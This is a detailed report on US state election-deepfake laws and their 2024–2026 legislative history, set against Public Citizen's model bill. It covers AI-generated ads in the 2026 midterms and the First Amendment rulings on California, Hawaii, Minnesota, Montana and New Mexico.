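Maryland went much further than the model. The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), which took effect on 1 June, forbids certain deepfakes year-round, whether or not they are labeled. Offenders face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. Prosecutors must prove that a person knowingly or recklessly created, used or spread a deepfake to produce materially false information, for a purpose such as influencing someone's vote. They must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition.

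That last element could limit the law considerably. If Jones's campaign posted Smith's fake confession in Maryland, a label would not protect the campaign, but prosecutors would still have to show harm to a voter. The statute does not define that harm, and as the Kansas Press Association article points out, misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically qualify.

Maryland's law is very different from the model but seems to include parts of it. Its exemptions refer to a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", a term that the statute never defines and the prohibition does not use. They also mention "materially deceptive audio or visual media", the phrase that was itself copied into the model without a definition.

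Public Citizen (2026) strongly supported the companion bill in the Maryland House, and its lobbyist Craig Holman argued that states may prohibit fraud on voters. In Maine, Holman had defended a disclaimer proposal by arguing that it did not prohibit deepfakes. The group prefers labels, but its support for the Maryland bill shows that it does not oppose bans on principle.

California's new law, AB 502, amends a 2024 statute that the courts had already blocked. That statute prohibited knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content about candidates and officials within 120 days before an election and, in some cases, up to 60 days after it, according to Plural Policy's *AB 502*. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* (2025) describes the bill as narrowing that prohibition. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 502* (2025) names the California Initiative for Technology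 and Democracy, rather than Public Citizen, as the bill's source.

California's AB 502 passed the Assembly 75-0 in April 2025, but the final vote in August 2026 was 61-17, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502*. By then legislators had added an urgency clause, so the bill took effect as soon as it became law on 19 September, about six weeks before the midterms. The same day, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate bill that extends the state's older deepfake prohibition from 2027 to 2031, according to *Newsom Signs Election Protection Laws Creating Felonies for Ballot Interference* (2026).

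### Vetoes, stalled bills and industry objections

Louisiana's governor vetoed two election deepfake bills in June 2024, and Virginia's governor vetoed two in March 2025. Louisiana passed a disclaimer law in 2026 that excludes candidates for federal office. If an unlabelled ad damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters, the penalty is a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Both chambers of Virginia's legislature passed a new bill in 2026, but it failed in March.

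Most unsuccessful bills never reached a governor. In its Vermont slides, Public Citizen blamed a lack of time in the legislative session, which is plausible but omits opposition to the bills. In Rhode Island, a 2024 bill passed the House and died in a Senate committee. Ocean State Media's *After Winning Over House for Second Year, Fate of Election Deepfakes Bill* (2025) reports that the secretary of state, Gregg Amore, attributed this to broadcasters and technology companies, which feared lawsuits over unlabelled ads placed by others. The sponsors rewrote the bill to put the legal risk on candidates, campaigns and political action committees. The new version passed the House 64-1 in 2025 and became law that July.

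The American Civil Liberties Union of Rhode Island still objected, arguing that the wording treated any synthetic media as deceptive and that political speech needs room even for material that some people consider misleading. The revisions had addressed the companies' complaint about who would be liable, but the ACLU opposed regulating the speech itself. Like Rhode Island, Vermont, Montana and South Dakota gave platforms and paid broadcasters more protection than the model does.

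In February 2026, the Massachusetts House passed two bills almost unanimously. One would have banned maliciously deceptive campaign media within 90 days of an election, and the other would have required labels on AI-generated political ads. The Senate did not act on either, and the tracker records both as having failed in July. During the 2026 campaign, a Republican candidate for governor used a clone of Governor Maura Healey's voice in an Instagram ad. Legislators introduced another bill in October, too late for the election.

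### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress could preempt, or override, much of this state legislation. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed using a budget bill to stop states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Public Citizen opposed the plan and warned that it would undo the states' work on deepfakes. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas pushed for a similar pause in the Senate, but senators voted 99-1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

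In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft preemption legislation. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, so the order's effect on these laws depends on judges and Congress. State election deepfake laws remained in effect during the 2026 campaign. In late August, Curi and Deehan reported that Congress had set no federal baseline for election deepfakes, and that House Democrats planned to push for a law in 2027 if they won control of the House.

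### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns and their allies used AI far more openly in 2026 than in earlier elections. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing Poynter, reported that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and attributed about 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple means little because it implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, but $187 million is still a large sum.

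By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 video ads made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The share without disclosure had been about the same in early September, when the project had identified 164 ads.

This does not mean that 70% of the ads broke the law, because the total includes harmless uses, such as AI images in place of stock footage, that a disclaimer law aimed at deceptive depictions would not cover. Other ads ran in states without a law, outside the restricted period, or in federal races that the state law excluded. Some may have qualified as parody. The figures also can't show whether the laws made campaigns more likely to use labels. Testing that would take a comparison of similar ads in states with and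 without a disclaimer requirement.

Walker (2026) reported on 2 October, in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*, that candidates had begun to complain. The clearest test of a state law came from Texas, where Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint in September against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. Patrick's campaign had run AI-generated ads that put her at a football game, wearing a shirt on which the state's name had become "taxes". A spokesperson defended the video as "obvious parody", but the campaign took the ads down.

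Texas restricts deceptive deepfake ads for the 30 days before an election, which began on 4 October in 2026. Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Montana avoided this dispute by tying its restricted period to the start of voting. The model law's 90-day period would have begun in early August, but Patrick's campaign could still have relied on the parody exemption.

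The other disputes Walker described involved cease-and-desist letters, which are private demands that don't require a deepfake statute. In Wisconsin, lawyers for the Democratic congressional candidate Rebecca Cooke wrote to her opponent, Representative Derrick Van Orden, about a fake video that showed her saying she wanted to take advantage of "as much corruption as possible". He replied publicly with an AI-generated duck yelling "cease and desist". In North Carolina, Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter to state senator Michael Lee, although the state had no law against AI in campaign ads.

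Walker reported no fine or injunction in any of these cases. Patrick's campaign withdrew its ads, but it may have done so because of bad publicity rather than the complaint.

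## Free-speech challenges in court, 2024 to 2026

Courts have ruled on state laws that share some features of Public Citizen's model bill, but not on the bill itself, because nobody can sue to block a draft. By December 2026, federal judges had blocked enforcement of laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, in some cases only for the people who sued. Minnesota's ban remained in force.

### How courts test these laws

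Laws on election deepfakes usually face strict scrutiny because they are content-based, meaning they apply to a video depending on what it shows. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no alternative that burdens less speech would work, even a more expensive one.

Speech does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours. Defamation and fraud are unprotected, but they typically require proof that the falsehood harmed somebody.

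A disclaimer requirement also raises a compelled-speech problem, because it makes speakers say something they would otherwise leave out. Courts have accepted some compelled statements in politics, such as the line naming an ad's sponsor, by applying a more lenient test called exacting scrutiny. States want courts to apply the same test to AI disclaimers.

To challenge a law in court, a person must first have standing, which means a real or imminent injury from that law. Speakers can sue without breaking the law if they intend to say something it arguably forbids and face a credible threat of enforcement. Courts count staying silent out of fear as an injury.

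### California's rule for platforms

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", released a parody campaign video, labelled as such, in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and on 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued minutes after the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the non-profit firm representing him. The satire website The Babylon Bee, the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert and the platforms X and Rumble later joined the litigation.

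One of the laws, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to remove or label certain deepfakes, provide a way for users to report them, and respond to each report within 36 hours. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for X and Rumble. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that Section 230 preempts the law as applied to the two platforms. Mendez did not rule on their First Amendment claims.

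Section 230 bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's decision, and Mendez treated adding a label as similar to editing. California appealed in September 2025, arguing that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion and so does not treat them as publishers. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) replies that Section 230 prevents states from taking away that discretion. X's argument is stronger, because on California's theory a state could avoid Section 230 by making its instructions to platforms more rigid.

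No decision from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and Hawaii, was known by early December 2026. In the meantime, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service. That agreement ends if the appeals court vacates the judgment, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom filed for Rumble and the satirists.

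The model bill has no reporting or removal system, but a state that used it to fine X for hosting a user's deepfake would face the same objection. Section 230 also protects any "user" of an online service from liability as the publisher of someone else's material. A private person who reposts a stranger's deepfake might therefore escape the model's penalties, even if they should have known it was fake.

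### California's rule for speakers

The other law, AB 2839, applied to people who distribute deepfakes. It allowed labelled deepfakes only in limited cases, including satire and candidates' deepfakes of themselves, so for most speakers it was a ban. On 2 October 2024, Mendez issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues, and California did not appeal. He ruled for the satirists on 29 August 2025 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

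Mendez found that the law discriminated in three ways. It singled out speech about candidates and elections. It punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes likely to help one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also treated broadcasters and websites more leniently than ordinary speakers.

California compared its law to the rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm. Intent to deceive voters did not make up for this low standard of harm, since *Alvarez* protects even some deliberate lies. He was also concerned that anyone who received a deepfake could sue over it, which invited malicious lawsuits.

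Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections. The evidence included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice presented as President Biden's urged people not to vote. But the law failed because California had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Candidates could already sue for defamation, and he pointed to fact-checking and to Community Notes, X's system for users to add corrections to posts.

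The disclaimer rule for satire failed too. The required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory label on a parody "would kill the joke". California offered to drop the size rule, but he found the remaining requirement would still single out satire and leave more harmful deception unlabelled.

The judge also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might win over some voters and repel others, so a speaker could not know whether it would harm the candidate. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

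The order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. Its reasoning applies to the whole law, but it does not formally protect anyone else. The state's appeal concerns only AB 2655, and legislators have since narrowed AB 2839 through AB 502.

### Hawaii's disclaimer law

Hawaii's Act 191 is closer to the model bill because it was a disclaimer law. The Babylon Bee challenged it alongside Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels".

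Hawaii argued that neither plaintiff had standing, partly because no reasonable viewer would believe self-described satire. Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii disagreed in *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 30 January. She noted that people had mistaken Babylon Bee articles for real news, that Act 191 had no exemption for satire, and that the state had never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs.

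Park applied strict scrutiny to both Hawaii's prohibition and its option of adding a disclaimer. Like Mendez, she found a compelling interest in election integrity and then considered the alternatives. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether corrections can catch up with a deepfake, but they agreed that teaching people to recognise false media would help. The state's expert objected mainly that education would cost more than a ban, but a state may not restrict speech to save money or effort.

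Park also found the law too broad. The state admitted that the law could apply to a private message seen by one person. The law also punished anyone who recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted, a standard she considered too subjective for speakers or prosecutors to apply reliably.

The judge can be criticized for accepting corrections as an alternative because they appeared viable, without resolving the experts' disagreement about how well they work. But Hawaii had the burden of proof, and nothing in the law's legislative history showed that legislators had considered a milder option. Her injunction bars the state officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, not just the plaintiffs. No appeal is known.

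### Minnesota's ban survives for now

Minnesota's law is an outright ban with no exemption for parody, so it looks more vulnerable than Hawaii's. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, challenged it in September 2024. The law has survived because the courts have not decided whether it is constitutional.

The district court refused a preliminary injunction in January 2025. It held that Kohls lacked standing because the law did not cover videos he had labelled as parody. Franson had standing because she had shared a copy of the Harris video that Elon Musk had posted without the label. But she had voted for the law in 2023 and waited more than a year to sue, which undercut her claim to need urgent relief. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, affirmed on 9 February 2026 and later denied a rehearing, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls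 v. Ellison* (2024).

The state filed an expert declaration from the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock to show that free speech could not counteract deepfakes. The judge excluded the declaration, which cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented.

X Corp. filed a separate suit against the Minnesota law in 2025, and the district court ruled on the company's standing that December. The suit was still pending after the Eighth Circuit's decision, when the institute reported that Kohls and Franson's case was on hold for possible coordination with it. The court's reasoning against Kohls does not apply well to X, because X hosts posts by users who never label them.

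The Minnesota and Hawaii courts treated satirists differently. In Hawaii, Park asked only whether the law arguably covered their work, while the Minnesota court concluded that a parody label took Kohls's videos outside the law. The model bill expressly exempts satire, which would make it harder for Kohls or The Babylon Bee to show standing. The exemption would not stop a campaign or political committee from showing standing if it wanted to use unlabelled deepfakes in earnest.

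### Montana, New Mexico and Maryland

A plaintiff of that kind has already succeeded in Montana, whose law defines a deepfake in almost the same words as the model law. In September 2026, a federal judge in Helena ruled that the state could not enforce its AI law against a former state lawmaker and his political action committee, O'Neil (2026) reported in *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*. Charles (2026), in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*, attributes the decision to the First Amendment.

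The Montana ruling is the one closest to the model's text, but it is not a ruling on the model. Montana's law shares its definition with Public Citizen's draft, and a court can block a law without finding fault with its definition. The case also shows that challenges no longer come only from professional satirists.

The Babylon Bee sued again on 11 August 2026, this time over New Mexico's HB 182. The Washington Times (2026) describes two rules in the law. One requires disclaimers on political ads made with AI, including some satire. The other makes it an offence to distribute deceptive media within 90 days of an election with intent to mislead voters, and exempts satire. Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* (2026) emphasises that the disclaimer rule applies all year and that fines can reach $20,000. Public Citizen's model is closer to the second rule, so a ruling against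 the year-round disclaimer on satire might not affect the model much. No ruling in the case is known.

No lawsuit against Maryland's ban is known either. In *Maryland's proposed deepfake criminalization threatens the First Amendment* (2026), its testimony on the companion bill, the libertarian Reason Foundation objected to criminal penalties based on subjectively defined terms. Maryland's ban requires actual or intended harm to a voter, which partly answers the courts' complaint about speculative harm. But the state can imprison people even for labelled deepfakes, so it would struggle to show that it chose the least restrictive effective measure.

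### The model bill under the same reasoning

The table compares the model with the two laws that courts have examined most fully.

| | California AB 2839 | Hawaii Act 191 | Model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a label make a deepfake lawful? | Only in limited cases | Yes | Yes |
| Satire and parody | Label required | No exemption | Exempt without a label |
| Harm or intent | Reasonably likely to cause harm | Reckless about the risk of harm or of changing votes | Intended to injure a reputation or deceive a voter |
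| Private parties who may sue | Anyone who receives the deepfake | Depicted people, candidates likely to be injured, voter organisations | Depicted candidate |
| Private damages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Size of written disclaimer | Often large enough to fill the screen | At least as large as the largest other text | Readable by the average viewer |

Public Citizen's draft avoids several faults the judges criticised. Only the depicted candidate can seek an injunction, and nobody can collect damages, so the bill gives strangers no reason to file malicious suits. Satirists do not have to add a label that would spoil the joke. The 90-day period is much shorter than Hawaii's, which ran from February of each election year to the general election.

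The old type-size rule would have been a serious legal weakness, since Hawaii's was nearly identical. Park's ruling came between the two known versions of the model law, so Public Citizen may have dropped the rule in response.

Other parts of the model remain open to challenge. Subdivision (b) defines the restricted material by its subject, so strict scrutiny would probably apply. The definition requires an intent to injure or deceive but no actual harm, and Mendez held that intent alone does not turn a lie into fraud. A candidate who sues does not have to show damage, and the election agency can impose a fine without receiving a complaint.

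Because the bill covers fakes that "injure the reputation" of a candidate, critics can object that it punishes criticism but not praise. The definition partly answers this objection by also covering fakes meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", including flattering ones. For a similar reason, Park did not find that Hawaii's law discriminated by viewpoint on its face, but she thought it would probably do so in practice, since nobody sues over a fake that helps them. That criticism applies even more strongly to the model, which lets only the depicted candidate sue. This limit reduces the risk of abuse but leaves enforcement against flattering fakes entirely to the election agency.

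Subdivision (c) covers anyone who "should have known" that a clip was a deepfake. This threshold is lower than Hawaii's recklessness standard, which failed in court, and lower than the standard in defamation law, where a public official must prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Under the model law, a volunteer who carelessly shared a convincing fake could face a fine even if the candidate could not win a defamation suit. Vermont's stricter knowledge requirement avoids this problem.

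The disclaimer in subdivision (d) is compelled speech, and it goes further than naming a sponsor because it makes speakers comment on the reliability of their own message. A state could still argue for exacting scrutiny, the more lenient test, because the model does not cover satire and Mendez rejected that test partly because satirical work is creative. But he also held that strict scrutiny would apply even outside satire, and Park took a similar view of compelled political speech. A court outside the Ninth Circuit might disagree.

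The audio rule is the weakest part of the disclaimer clause because the readings can fill more than a quarter of a short radio ad. Mendez cited a Ninth Circuit decision that rejected a health warning covering 20% of a commercial advertisement, even though commercial speech gets less protection than political speech. A single short reading would be easier to defend.

Subdivision (e) exempts broadcasters and news publishers. Both courts treated such distinctions between speakers as a further reason for strict scrutiny. The exemptions are sensible, since a news programme has to be able to show a deepfake to debunk it. A legislator could keep that protection and weaken the objection by exempting anyone who shares a deepfake to report on it or expose it.

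On this reasoning, a court in the Ninth Circuit would probably strike down a law based on the current model. The judges objected mainly that the states had not shown why milder measures would fail, and changing the model's definitions or penalties would not address that objection.

### Narrower laws and the states' replies

Mendez suggested several narrower laws. A state could prohibit false statements about when, where and how to vote, which a court can check against the official rules. He cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks restrictions on such lies pose fewer problems, though he would give lies about election campaigns complete immunity. A state could also require proof that a falsehood interfered with voting, or allow only candidates who were actually harmed to sue.

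These alternatives would leave much of the model law's purpose unfulfilled. A law on voting procedures would not cover a fake video of Smith confessing to a bribe. Smith could sue Jones's campaign for defamation, but damages would probably come long after the election, and courts seldom order speech taken down before they have decided a case. Defamation law would help even less with a fake in which Smith merely endorsed an unpopular tax.

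The satirists' lawyers would rely on corrections and education instead. Their expert witness Christopher Lucas, quoted in the Alliance Defending Freedom brief, said that studies comparing deepfakes with false text generally find small or statistically insignificant effects from deepfakes. He also warned that a ban could make voters too trusting of whatever they still saw. California and Hawaii replied that deepfakes are unusually memorable and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. Experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky partly support this reply, since some viewers relied on a fake confession even after a warning. But the same finding weakens the case for disclaimer laws, because a state must also show that its label would help.

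Public Citizen has defended its approach by arguing that the First Amendment does not protect fraud and that a disclaimer requirement promotes transparency without restricting speech. Mendez rejected the comparison with fraud because California did not require proof that anyone had relied on the fake or been injured, and the model law does not require it either. Park's ruling against Hawaii's law undercuts the transparency argument because that law already allowed disclosure, which Cooksey had argued in 2024 was a milder alternative to a federal rule on deepfakes.

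To defend the model law, a state would need better evidence than California or Hawaii produced. Before voting, its legislators could test corrections, media education and the proposed disclaimer against one another, preferably with realistic campaign material. They could also require proof that a speaker acted knowingly rather than carelessly, and limit the law to paid campaign advertising. Those changes would leave out many private posts but strengthen the state's claim that it had restricted no more speech than necessary.
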